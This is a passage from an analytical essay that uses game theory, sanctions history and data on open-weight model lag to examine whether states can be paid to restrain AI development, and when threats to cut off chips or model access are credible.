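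To secure restraint with chips, Washington would therefore do better to offer access to future generations than to threaten to stop selling older ones. It would have to say in advance which limits on AI development would earn the licences and which breaches would end them. It would also have to keep the licences out of its disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that it could do this, so the offer would probably need to start with a delivery that China could use straight away.

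## Will the provider really cut off the benefits?

Iraq and Libya had reason to doubt that good behaviour would be rewarded, but a recipient may also doubt that the provider would cut off the benefits after a breach. Ending them may not undo a breakout, and the provider has reasons to keep supplying them. If it stopped, its companies would lose a customer, its diplomats would lose some influence, and it might no longer be able to monitor the recipient's programme. In November 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the consortium that supplied the country with fuel oil under the Agreed Framework suspended deliveries. By the end of December, North Korea had ordered out the inspectors who were monitoring its plutonium facilities.

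Suppose the recipient thinks that, after a breakout, the provider will cut it off with probability π and otherwise keep supplying it. The leverage of 80 in the running example shrinks to 80π, which is enough to offset a breakout gain of 50 only if π is at least 0.625. The arithmetic is the same as when the provider might not discover the breakout, so at a 50% chance of a cut-off the recipient again needs a benefit of 12 a year. The provider in the earlier example would provide at most 10.8, so doubt about whether it would carry out the cut-off is enough to prevent a deal.

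This doubt also compounds any doubt about detection. If a recipient sees an 80% chance that the provider will discover a breakout at once, and an 80% chance that it will then cut off the benefits, the recipient faces a 64% chance of losing them, which is barely enough to deter it. If each chance were 75%, the combined chance would be about 56%, and the recipient would break out.

### When does revocation pay?

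A threat to stop cash payments is easy to believe because stopping them saves the provider money. The threat is harder to believe when the provider also gains from supplying the benefit. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach would rather race than wait, but a provider may have no such immediate reason to cut off the benefits.

Suppose that revocation would cost the provider 4 a year, after counting whatever it saves. If it considered only this recipient, it would keep supplying it. But five other recipients have similar bargains, and the restraint of each is worth 3 a year to the provider. If leniency would raise each one's chance of defecting by x, the provider can expect to lose 5 × 3 × x, or 15x, a year by being lenient. Revocation pays if

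15x > 4

so x must be above about 0.27. An increase of 0.3 would cost the provider 4.5 a year, and it would revoke the benefits. An increase of 0.2 would cost it only 3, and it would not.

The result is fragile even at 0.3. With four other recipients instead of five, leniency would cost the provider 3.6 a year, and the provider would choose leniency. It would also choose leniency if the other recipients would take two years to defect. Revocation costs the provider 40 in present value, starting now. The defections that follow leniency would cost it 45 if they also started now, but only about 36 if they started in two years.

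The hardest number to estimate is x, because the other recipients have to guess how the provider would treat them from how it treated another recipient. They may learn little from leniency towards an ally whose help the provider needed in a war, as the United States needed Pakistan's in the 1980s.

The other recipients may not learn much from a revocation. If one of the five recipients defects anyway, only four will be watching the next defection, and the provider will no longer gain by punishing it. The others can work this out in advance, so a revocation will impress them only if they think the provider may have another reason to be firm, such as a law or an angry public.

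### Why might both sides prefer a new deal?

In the analysis so far, the provider has decided alone, but after a breach the two governments can talk. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that subgame perfection guarantees only that no player would abandon a punishment alone. If the punishment hurts both players, they may agree to abandon it together, and a player who expects this has little reason to fear being punished for cheating.

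Lecture notes by Ray (2006) give a small example in which two players meet twice. In each round, they can settle on a good outcome that gives each player 3 or a bad one that gives each player 1, and neither player can gain by deviating alone from either outcome. They could instead get 4 each, but then either could get 5 by cheating.

If the players cannot talk between the rounds, they can get 4 each in the first by threatening to respond to cheating with the bad outcome in the second. Ignoring discounting, an honest player gets 4 + 3 = 7 and a cheater gets 5 + 1 = 6. But if they can talk, they will forgive any cheating and choose the good outcome in the second round. A cheater then gets 5 + 3 = 8, so the most the players can sustain is 3 each per round, for a total of 6 each instead of 7.

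A benefits bargain could fail in the same way. After a breakout, the provider might still want the recipient to promise not to sell its new system or build a stronger one. Suppose the promise is worth 8 a year to the provider and the recipient would give it for 6. Both would prefer this deal to a permanent cut-off. But a recipient that foresees the deal values breakout at 50 + 60 = 110, compared with 100 for keeping the original bargain. In this example, any new deal worth more than 5 a year to the recipient makes breakout profitable.

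### Penalties that the punisher doesn't mind

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would like to exchange for another situation the same equilibrium could produce. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

For very patient players, Farrell and Maskin show what the punishment for each player must look like. The offender must do worse during it than under the agreement, even if it resists as well as it can. The other player must do at least as well as under the agreement, so that it has no wish to forgive. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the proof that these conditions are enough, and repaired it with slightly more demanding ones.)

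The prisoner's dilemma has a punishment of this kind. In Farrell and Maskin's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual cheating gives each 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. After a breach, the offender must cooperate for a time while the victim cheats. One round of this lowers the offender's payoff by 3, which outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating if the discount factor is above a third. The victim gets 3 instead of the usual 2, so it would lose by pardoning the offender early.

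Other games allow a narrower range of outcomes. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each receives at least 32% of it. A firm that received more than 68% would lose too much by punishing its partner. By the same logic, a provider that gets most of the gains from a bargain has the most to lose by suspending it.

The penalty for a small breach that the recipient can undo could be a year of restraint without benefits. If restraint is worth 12 a year to the provider and it normally gives 10 in benefits in return, its gain rises from 2 to 12 during the penalty year. The recipient gets only 2 that year, from other sources, but it will accept the penalty because doing so and then returning to the bargain is worth 2 + 90 = 92, while breaking out is worth 70. The penalty deters violations worth up to 7.2, the present value of losing 8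 next year.

A full breakout is harder to punish this way, because the recipient has no restraint left to offer unless it can dismantle what it has built. The provider then needs a penalty that it loses nothing by imposing for some other reason. Ray describes a lender who decides which of two projects a borrower may invest in, and earns the same interest on both. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, the good project returns 30% to the borrower and the poor one returns 8%. If the law alone can make the borrower repay a loan of 100, the lender can safely lend 120 now by threatening to allow only the poor project next time, because it would lose no interest by carrying out the threat.

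A provider could similarly move a violator to an older AI model for the same fee. If that made the recipient 6 a year worse off, the threat would have leverage of 60, enough to deter breakout in the running example. But the provider must not lose anything by imposing the penalty. In Ray's example, if the poor project can absorb no more than 130 and the next loan would be 144, the lender would lend less and earn less interest by using the poor project. Both sides would then prefer the good project, and the threat would fail. A provider would face the same problem if the recipient rejected the older model and cancelled its contract.

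The definition also has weaknesses. Ray notes that repeating an equilibrium of the one-round game always satisfies it. In the bargain, an outcome with no benefits and no restraint therefore satisfies it, even if both governments know that a better arrangement exists. The definition also leaves out how anyone proposes a new deal. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models this step and finds that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. A punishment that hurt both countries might survive, for example, if a minister who proposed leniency would lose office.

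### Does a larger coalition punish less?

The provider in the imagined case is a coalition, and cutting off the benefits would harm all its members. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) applies renegotiation-proofness to treaties among many states. As membership grows, punishing one defector does more total harm to the other members, until they would collectively prefer to overlook the breach.

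*The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004) explains Getting Even, the strategy behind this result. After a breach, the offender must contribute alone for one round while the other members contribute nothing. Suppose each contribution costs its contributor 3.5 and is worth 1 to every country, including the contributor.

| Members of the treaty | What each punisher gets by forgiving | What it gets by punishing |
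|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 |

Four members will carry out the punishment and five will not. If a contribution cost 9.5, the treaty could hold ten members, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can secure full cooperation among all 200 or so countries only when there is little to gain from it. He reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about environmental treaties among many countries in his earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

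Barrett's model fits a pause among several AI powers better than a benefits bargain. If one power broke the pause and the others resumed development in response, they would endanger themselves again. The model covers only goods from which nobody can be excluded, such as a stable climate, but a provider can cut off one country's computing time and keep supplying the rest. Barrett contrasts the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members and which nearly every country has joined.

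The model also did badly in a laboratory experiment that Helland and Hovi designed to match it closely. They found very little support for the two predictions they tested, that more people cooperate when contributing costs more and that group size makes no difference to how many cooperate. The experiment doesn't settle whether governments would forgive a breach, but it is a reason not to use this formula to set the size of a coalition.

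### Will a government enforce a cut-off on its own firms?

A government that announces a cut-off still has to make its companies obey. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, argue that it may not want to, because companies that leave the target's market lose sales to foreign competitors. The same loss gives the companies a reason to evade the sanctions.

If the company has a small market share, the target can easily manage without it. If the share is large, a cut-off would hurt the target badly but would also cost the company so much that the government is unlikely to enforce it. Bapat and Kwon therefore expect sanctions to work best when the sender's firms have a moderate share.

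As an invented example, suppose a provider's leverage under full enforcement is 240 times its market share, and the chance of enforcement is one minus that share.

| Market share | Leverage if enforced | Chance of enforcement | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 90% | 22 |
| 30% | 72 | 70% | 50 |
| 50% | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| 70% | 168 | 30% | 50 |
| 90% | 216 | 10% | 22 |

Only shares between about 30% and 70% would deter a breakout with a gain of 50. A provider that tried to gain leverage by making the recipient more dependent on its companies could end up with less.

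Bapat and Kwon tested their prediction on data about threatened and imposed sanctions, and found that sanctions were most likely to succeed when the sender's firms had a moderate market share in the target country. This supports the argument, although companies don't acquire market share at random, and countries where a sender's firms dominate may differ in other ways. The result also concerns trade that firms want to continue, and they would not resist in the same way if the government cut off a benefit that taxpayers fund and no company profits from.

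American chip policy gives some idea of the sums involved. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for that quarter, mainly for excess stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

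China had broken no restraint agreement, so this was not a test of revocation. The reversal also doesn't prove that Nvidia's losses changed the policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. If so, the episode suggests that a cut-off can also hurt the provider by provoking the recipient to retaliate. In the reputation example, if retaliation took another 2 a year from the provider, its total loss from revocation would rise from 4 to 6. Revocation would then be worthwhile only if leniency raised each of the other recipients' chance of defecting by more than 0.4, instead of 0.27.

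### Making the threat harder to abandon

A legislature can require the government to end the benefits after a breach, as the US Congress did with its nonproliferation laws in the 1970s. Such a law helps by adding a political penalty for leniency. If leniency raised each of the five other recipients' chance of defecting by 0.2, the provider would lose 3 a year as a result, and a political penalty worth more than 1 a year would then make revocation worthwhile.

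But somebody still has to declare a breach. From 1985, the Pressler Amendment barred most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year through 1989. Bush declined to do so in October 1990, and the aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then, so the United States needed Pakistan less, though Pakistan's programme had also advanced. The law eventually ended the aid, but it didn't stop presidents from waiting until the United States had less to lose by ending it.

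A stricter law would leave the president less room for judgement. It would also cut off innocent recipients after false alarms and make it harder to restore benefits to a government that had returned to compliance.

A coalition can make its threat more credible by changing what happens when its members disagree. Suppose it has five members who decide independently. Each is 80% likely to favour a cut-off after a real breach, and 2% likely to want one for unrelated reasons in an ordinary year. The voting rule then makes a large difference to how likely a cut-off is.

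| Rule | Chance of a cut-off after a breach | Yearly chance of an undeserved cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to stop | 33% | Almost none |
| Any one can stop | Almost 100% | 9.6% |
| Three of the five can stop | 94% | Less than 0.01% |

If every member must agree to stop the benefits, the chance of a cut-off is well below the 62.5% that deterrence requires. If any one member can stop them, the chance is high enough, but the yearly risk of an undeserved withdrawal rises above about 6.7%, the level at which a benefit of 10 becomes too small. A majority vote avoids both problems here. In reality, allies influence one another, and a recipient with influence over three of them could block a cut-off.

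The Iran nuclear deal included a version of the one-member rule. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The procedure prevented them from vetoing the sanctions' return but did not oblige them to help with enforcement.

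The provider can also choose benefits that are cheap to stop. It can end access to a model on its own machines with a command, or issue licences that expire unless it renews them. This saves the effort of recovering equipment, but the company still loses the customer. If other customers are waiting for the same computing time, the company can resell it and loses little. In the reputation example, reducing the cost of revocation from 4 to 1 would make it worthwhile if leniency raised the others' chance of defecting by only 0.07. A cheap shut-off is also easier to misuse, and a recipient may ask for a larger benefit to accept that risk. (A provider might also stop paying because its growing lead had made the recipient's restraint less valuable.)

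Where resale is difficult, the government could promise to buy the computing time that a company could no longer sell to the recipient. The company would then have less reason to lobby against a cut-off, and taxpayers would pay only if one happened. But the government might not need the computing time, and buying it would not restore the lost influence or bring the inspectors back.

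## What if the recipient can get the same benefits elsewhere?

Cutting off benefits may do the recipient little harm, because another supplier can replace them. The running example already allows for some replacement, since the recipient gets 2 a year after a breakout. If a rival supplier could provide another 3 a year, the post-breakout payoff would rise to 5, and the smallest benefit that deters breakout would rise from 7 to 10. Leverage at a benefit of 10 would fall from 80 to 50, which only just matches the breakout gain and leaves no margin for slow detection, false alarms or doubts about the provider's resolve. The provider could raise the benefit, but in the earlier example it will provide at most 10.8 a year, so a post-breakout payoff above 5.8 a year would end the bargain.

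Another supplier weakens the threat if its help substitutes for the provider's benefits or arrives only after a breakout. A second AI model can be a substitute, because a hospital that already has a good model gains little from another. Cash from two sources adds up, so a rival's cash doesn't weaken the threat if the recipient gets it whether or not it breaks out. If a rival gives 3 a year on those terms, the recipient has 13 a year inside the bargain and 5 outside it. It still loses 8 a year by breaking out, and leverage stays at 80.

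### Models that nobody can recall

The easiest substitute for access to frontier AI is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models for hacking ability, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer can never withdraw weights it has published. If a provider cuts off access to its own model, the recipient can still use the best open one.

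How much the recipient loses depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier and how fast the value of frontier access grows. If an open model is worth what frontier access was worth when the frontier was at the same level, a cut-off costs the recipient this share of the value:

1 − 2^(−lag/doubling time)

If the lag is 4 months and the value doubles every 12 months, the recipient loses about 21% of the value. If the value doubles every 6 months, the recipient loses about 37%. The next table assumes that frontier access is the whole benefit and is worth 10 every year.

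| Lag | Value doubles every | Share lost in a cut-off | Leverage | Smallest benefit that deters breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 16% | 16 | 31 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 21% | 21 | 24 |
| 7 months | 12 months | 33% | 33 | 15 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 29% | 29 | 17 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 37% | 37 | 13.5 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 55% | 55 | 9 |

A benefit of 10 is enough only when the lag is long and growth is fast. All the other combinations require more than the 10.8 that the provider would give.

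The doubling times are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast the value of frontier access grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. But a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to a hospital.

There is better evidence on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Mozilla estimates the lag at about 4.4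 months.

The best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on AISI's hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

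The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. On this measure, the lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

These figures may understate the real gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If a measured lag of four months were really eight, the recipient would lose 37% even with a 12-month doubling time. Epoch also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so a provider that could offer those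 would have more to withhold.

The calculation assumes that somebody keeps publishing new models after the breakout. Nobody can recall published weights, but they go out of date. Suppose all open releases stopped on the day of the breakout, with a 4-month lag and a 12-month doubling time. If frontier access still counted as 10 a year, the recipient's downloaded model would be worth 7.9 in the first year and 4.0 in the second. From the third year on, the recipient would get only the 2 a year available from other sources. Leverage would be about 72 instead of 21, so the models the recipient has already downloaded matter much less than the new ones it expects to download.

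### What can't the recipient download?

An open model is of little use without chips and electricity. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, and a country's hospitals and firms would need many times that number. A recipient without enough chips could rent computing time abroad, but Kimi K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which narrows the choice of hosts.

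MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international halt to developing superintelligence, argues that states without large numbers of advanced chips could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. It adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not buy new ones would gradually lose its computing power. A provider that cuts off chips and cloud computing therefore also reduces the value of the open models the recipient has already downloaded.

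How much it reduces that value depends on the model, because some open models are cheap to run. In AISI's longest hacking test, a run cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models from the American company Anthropic. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the least capable, but a recipient short of chips might accept that for most everyday work.

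A recipient cannot download a substitute for money or military protection. Suppose the provider splits the benefit of 10 equally between frontier access and a package of payments and computing time. With a 4-month lag and a 12-month doubling time, a recipient that is cut off loses about 1 of the 5 from frontier access. If it cannot replace any of the 5 from the package, it loses about 6 in total, and leverage is 60. That is enough to deter breakout, but a rival provider that replaced 1 of the 5 from the package would remove nearly all the margin.

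### When does a rival gain by stepping in?

A rival can increase the benefits needed to secure restraint without supplying any itself. Suppose it offers the recipient 4 a year in benefits with no condition about AI. If these would replace what the provider supplies, the recipient needs 9 a year to hold back instead of 7. The recipient therefore has a reason to encourage rival offers even if it never means to accept one. If the rival valued the recipient's friendship enough to offer 6, the provider would need to supply 11 and would give up.

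The recipient has to decide whether to believe the rival's offer. After a breakout, the recipient would have no other source of benefits, so a lone rival could raise its prices or cut its help. Several rivals would threaten the bargain more, because competition would keep their terms generous.

A rival may supply the recipient even if it would have preferred the recipient not to break out. Cutting off a state that has already broken out doesn't undo the breakout. It can only discourage other states, and only if the other suppliers also refuse. Suppose there are two suppliers, and the recipient's business is worth 6 a year in total. If both cut it off, the deterrent effect on other states is worth 4 a year to each supplier. If only one does, the recipient loses little and the deterrent effect is worth nothing. The table shows what one supplier gets each year.

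| | The other cuts off | The other supplies |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts off | 4 | 0 |
| It supplies | 6 | 3 |

The suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by supplying, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint cut-off to joint supply. If the example were worth more than 6 to each, a supplier would refuse if it expected the other to refuse, but would still supply if it expected the other to supply.

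In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early examines more than 60 years of American sanctions and concludes that sanctions-busting by third countries is a leading reason they fail. Some outsiders trade with the target for profit, as businesses in the United Arab Emirates did with Iran. Others give it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Early also finds that close allies of the United States were often among the countries that traded most with the targets of its sanctions. An alliance between suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will all withhold the benefits.

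Outside help may cause only some of the sanctions failures linked to it, since a target with powerful friends could be hard to coerce even if they sent it nothing. But the profit motive alone would be a problem for a benefits bargain. As Bapat and Kwon argued, it also gives the provider's own companies a reason to resist a cut-off.

American and Chinese policy on exporting AI has encouraged competition of this kind. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries. Neither government required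 recipients to promise to stay below a limit on AI development. A country that expects offers from both governments has less to lose if one of them withdraws its benefits.

### A borrower that can save

Government debt is an example of how outside options can weaken a threat. Lenders can seldom seize a foreign government's property, so they may threaten never to lend to it again if it defaults. In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff show that this threat fails if the defaulter can still save or buy insurance abroad on market terms.

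Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years. In each bad year it borrows 40 at 10% interest, and in each good year it repays 44. One good year, it refuses to repay and instead deposits 36.4 in a foreign bank that also pays 10%. By the next year the deposit has grown to 40, the amount the country would have borrowed. It can do the same in every later good year, so it gains 7.6 each time and loses nothing in the bad years. Lenders who foresaw this would not have lent to it.

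Bulow and Rogoff's general argument allows for unpredictable harvests. The country defaults when its debt is high enough and uses the money it would have repaid to buy contracts that pay out when it needs money. They conclude that lenders need some other penalty, such as legal powers to interfere with the defaulter's trade.

A provider that sells model access at the market price is in a similar position to the lenders, because the recipient can take its money elsewhere. But no market sells a gift. If the provider gives the recipient benefits worth 10 a year, the recipient would have to pay somebody to replace them. Suppose the full replacement costs p a year. Breaking out and buying the replacement is worth

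50 + (10 − p)/(1 − 0.9)

which exceeds the 100 from keeping the bargain only if p is below 5. A market that charged 6 for the replacement would leave the bargain intact, but one that charged 4 would destroy it. The falling price of AI therefore weakens a free supply of models as a deterrent, but it does nothing to weaken a yearly payment in cash.

The result also depends on foreign banks honouring the defaulter's deposits. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000) shows that lending can survive without outside penalties if lenders cannot commit either. Similarly, a recipient that switched providers would risk being cut off by the new one too.

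### When rivals refuse together

Two suppliers that expect to face the same choice every year can sustain a joint cut-off. In the example above, each gets 4 a year if both refuse. One could get 6 by supplying alone, but afterwards both would supply and get only 3 each per year. By the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the joint cut-off can last if the discount factor is at least (6 − 4)/(6 − 3), or about 0.67.

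Secrecy makes this harder. A supplier that secretly delivers to the recipient gains 2 a year until the other supplier finds out, and then loses 1 a year because open competition returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, secret supply is worthwhile if it will stay hidden for at least four years. The suppliers therefore have to monitor each other as well as the recipient.

The United States and the Soviet Union may have managed something similar with nuclear weapons. Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that widespread nonproliferation was possible only because the superpowers colluded to coerce some states into compliance. On this account, coercion was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the benefits of a grand bargain, which left fewer states to coerce.

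By colluding, the superpowers could share the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's efforts. If only one superpower had disciplined its allies, it would have strained its alliances while its rival's stayed intact. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because they had seen early on how new nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. They support the theory with records of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty was made and enforced, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They infer that the treaty system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

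In the H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's book, Coe uses this argument to criticise Miller for neglecting the Soviet role. Miller found that dependence on the United States discouraged weapons programmes, which would be easier to explain if countries could not expect the Soviet Union to replace what the United States withdrew.

Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman overemphasise France's quarrels with NATO and China's break with the Soviet Union. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about a nuclear West Germany and to the approach of strategic parity, which pushed both sides to stabilise the Cold War in Europe. He adds that both governments put their broader strategy first when it conflicted with nonproliferation. If he is right, the cooperation depended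 on conditions that might not hold between the United States and China.

The United States and China would gain a lot of leverage by cooperating over AI. MIRI argues that if they and their close allies acted together, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce the most advanced AI chips. Cooperation could also limit access to open models. Raschka found that on 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose Chinese developers stopped publishing and American ones stayed as far behind as they are now. If the value of frontier access doubled every 12 months, a recipient that was cut off would lose about 29% of that value instead of 16%. If it doubled every 6 months, the loss would rise from 30% to 49%.

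Chinese developers and officials already hold back some capabilities for reasons of their own. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The company said the model scored 81% on its internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without such measures, though nobody had independently verified the results. China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. These measures suggest Beijing and Washington both want to keep some AI capabilities from spreading. But a recipient that had lost American support would mostly want chips, computing time and ordinary models, and China would still have commercial and diplomatic reasons to supply them.

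## What if the benefits help the recipient build what it gave up?

Some benefits make breakout more valuable. A provider that offers chips or engineering training in exchange for restraint is supplying things the recipient would need in order to abandon it. In the running example, suppose that each year's benefits add 3 to the breakout gain of 50. After ten years the gain is 80, equal to the provider's leverage. After eleven it is 83, and the recipient does better to break out. This can happen even if the recipient has kept its promise and the provider has made every delivery.

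A larger benefit may only delay breakout. If every unit of benefit adds 0.3 to the breakout gain, a benefit of 12 a year deters breakout for almost 14 years, and a benefit of 20 a year deters it for almost 22. The gain exceeds the provider's leverage within 34 years, however large the benefit.

Obsolescence helps the provider. Suppose a tenth of what the recipient has accumulated becomes useless each year. With a benefit of 10, the addition to the breakout gain levels off at 30, and the gain approaches 80 without passing it. If a fifth becomes useless each year, the addition levels off at 15, which leaves a comfortable margin. So it matters a lot how long the help stays useful. A chip may be out of date in five years, but an engineer's training can last for a career.

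### Concessions that strengthen the next demand

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies the general problem using a model in which two states share territory. In each period, one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. A war eliminates the loser, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. A state that gives up land therefore also weakens its position in the next round.

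Such a state may accept a small loss rather than fight early, while it still can, because war is destructive and conceding brings at least one more period of peace. The first state can usually find a demand just small enough for the other to grant, and can then do so again.

For example, suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that a war would cost the second state as much as two years' control of the whole territory. By Fearon's formula, the second state gives up 2% of the territory every year. If it starts with half, it has a fifth of the territory left after 15 years. A war is then worth nothing to it, so it surrenders the rest.

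How far the concessions go depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more land hardly changes the odds, the concessions stop at a stable division. If it changes them a lot, the state that starts out smaller loses all or nearly all of its land. War becomes possible when the next concession would make the odds jump, for instance because the land lies across a river that protects the defender. The weaker state may then fight, since its rival cannot commit to stopping after it crosses.

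The provider in a benefits bargain can make the same series of reasonable concessions, even though it faces no threat of invasion. Each year, it may lose less by sending another shipment of chips than it would from a breakout, even though the shipments together make the recipient's later demands harder to refuse. Money for hospitals shifts bargaining power much less. The danger lies in a delivery that takes the recipient past a threshold, such as the computing power needed for a frontier training run.

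### A pact to share older discoveries

Stafford and Trager reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, giving the other side technology can make the bargain last. Their draft still seems unpublished.

The model has a leader and a laggard in AI research. Knowledge comes in units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Each period has the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
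2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. Any discovery that advances the frontier has a fixed chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

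Each unit of knowledge brings a benefit in every later period. The two states split the benefit if both have the unit, and the leader gets all of it if only the leader does. The first state to reach transformative AI also wins a prize in every later period, while the other suffers a loss. The laggard can use knowledge from the leader without risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it.

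Without an agreement, the two states may race until one wins. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, the trailing state gives up once it falls far enough behind.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader withholds only the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently.

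The leader gains certainty that it will win, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting. The laggard becomes more capable every time the leader shares, but the leader has just advanced by the same amount, so the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader by breaking the pact stays the same.

### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

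In one of the paper's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten produces transformative AI. A lone researcher would therefore take 25 periods on average to produce it. Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. The winner's prize is 1 per period and the loser's loss is 4. Each state's research causes both states expected damage of 0.25 per period, and the discount factor is 0.95.

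With these numbers, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two units behind. Stafford and Trager show this in a graph, and one can also calculate from their assumptions how much each side gains or loses.

| Units the laggard is behind | Its chance of winning a race | Its gain from the pact, compared with racing | Leader's gain from sharing a discovery, compared with withholding it and racing |
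|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. As the gap widens, the pact appeals more to the laggard and less to the leader. When the leader shares a unit, it gives up half the benefit of that unit, or 0.45 per period, which is worth about 8.6 today. This loss is the same at every gap, but the danger the leader avoids by sharing shrinks as the laggard falls further behind.

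Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries are frequent, when any one of them is unlikely to produce transformative AI, when ordinary discoveries have moderate value, and when the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. High stakes give the leader a reason to share benefits to avoid a race, although one would expect them to make states race harder. If the loss from coming second were 1 per period instead of 4, the pact would fail at every gap, because the laggard would accept it even when close behind but the leader would fear a race too little to offer it.

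A moderate gap isn't always necessary for the laggard to stop research. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops without receiving a share of the benefits. If discoveries are worth more but accidents are damaging, the leader may share benefits with a laggard that has no hope of winning, only to keep it from causing accidents. If discoveries are worth too much, the two states race regardless of the gap.

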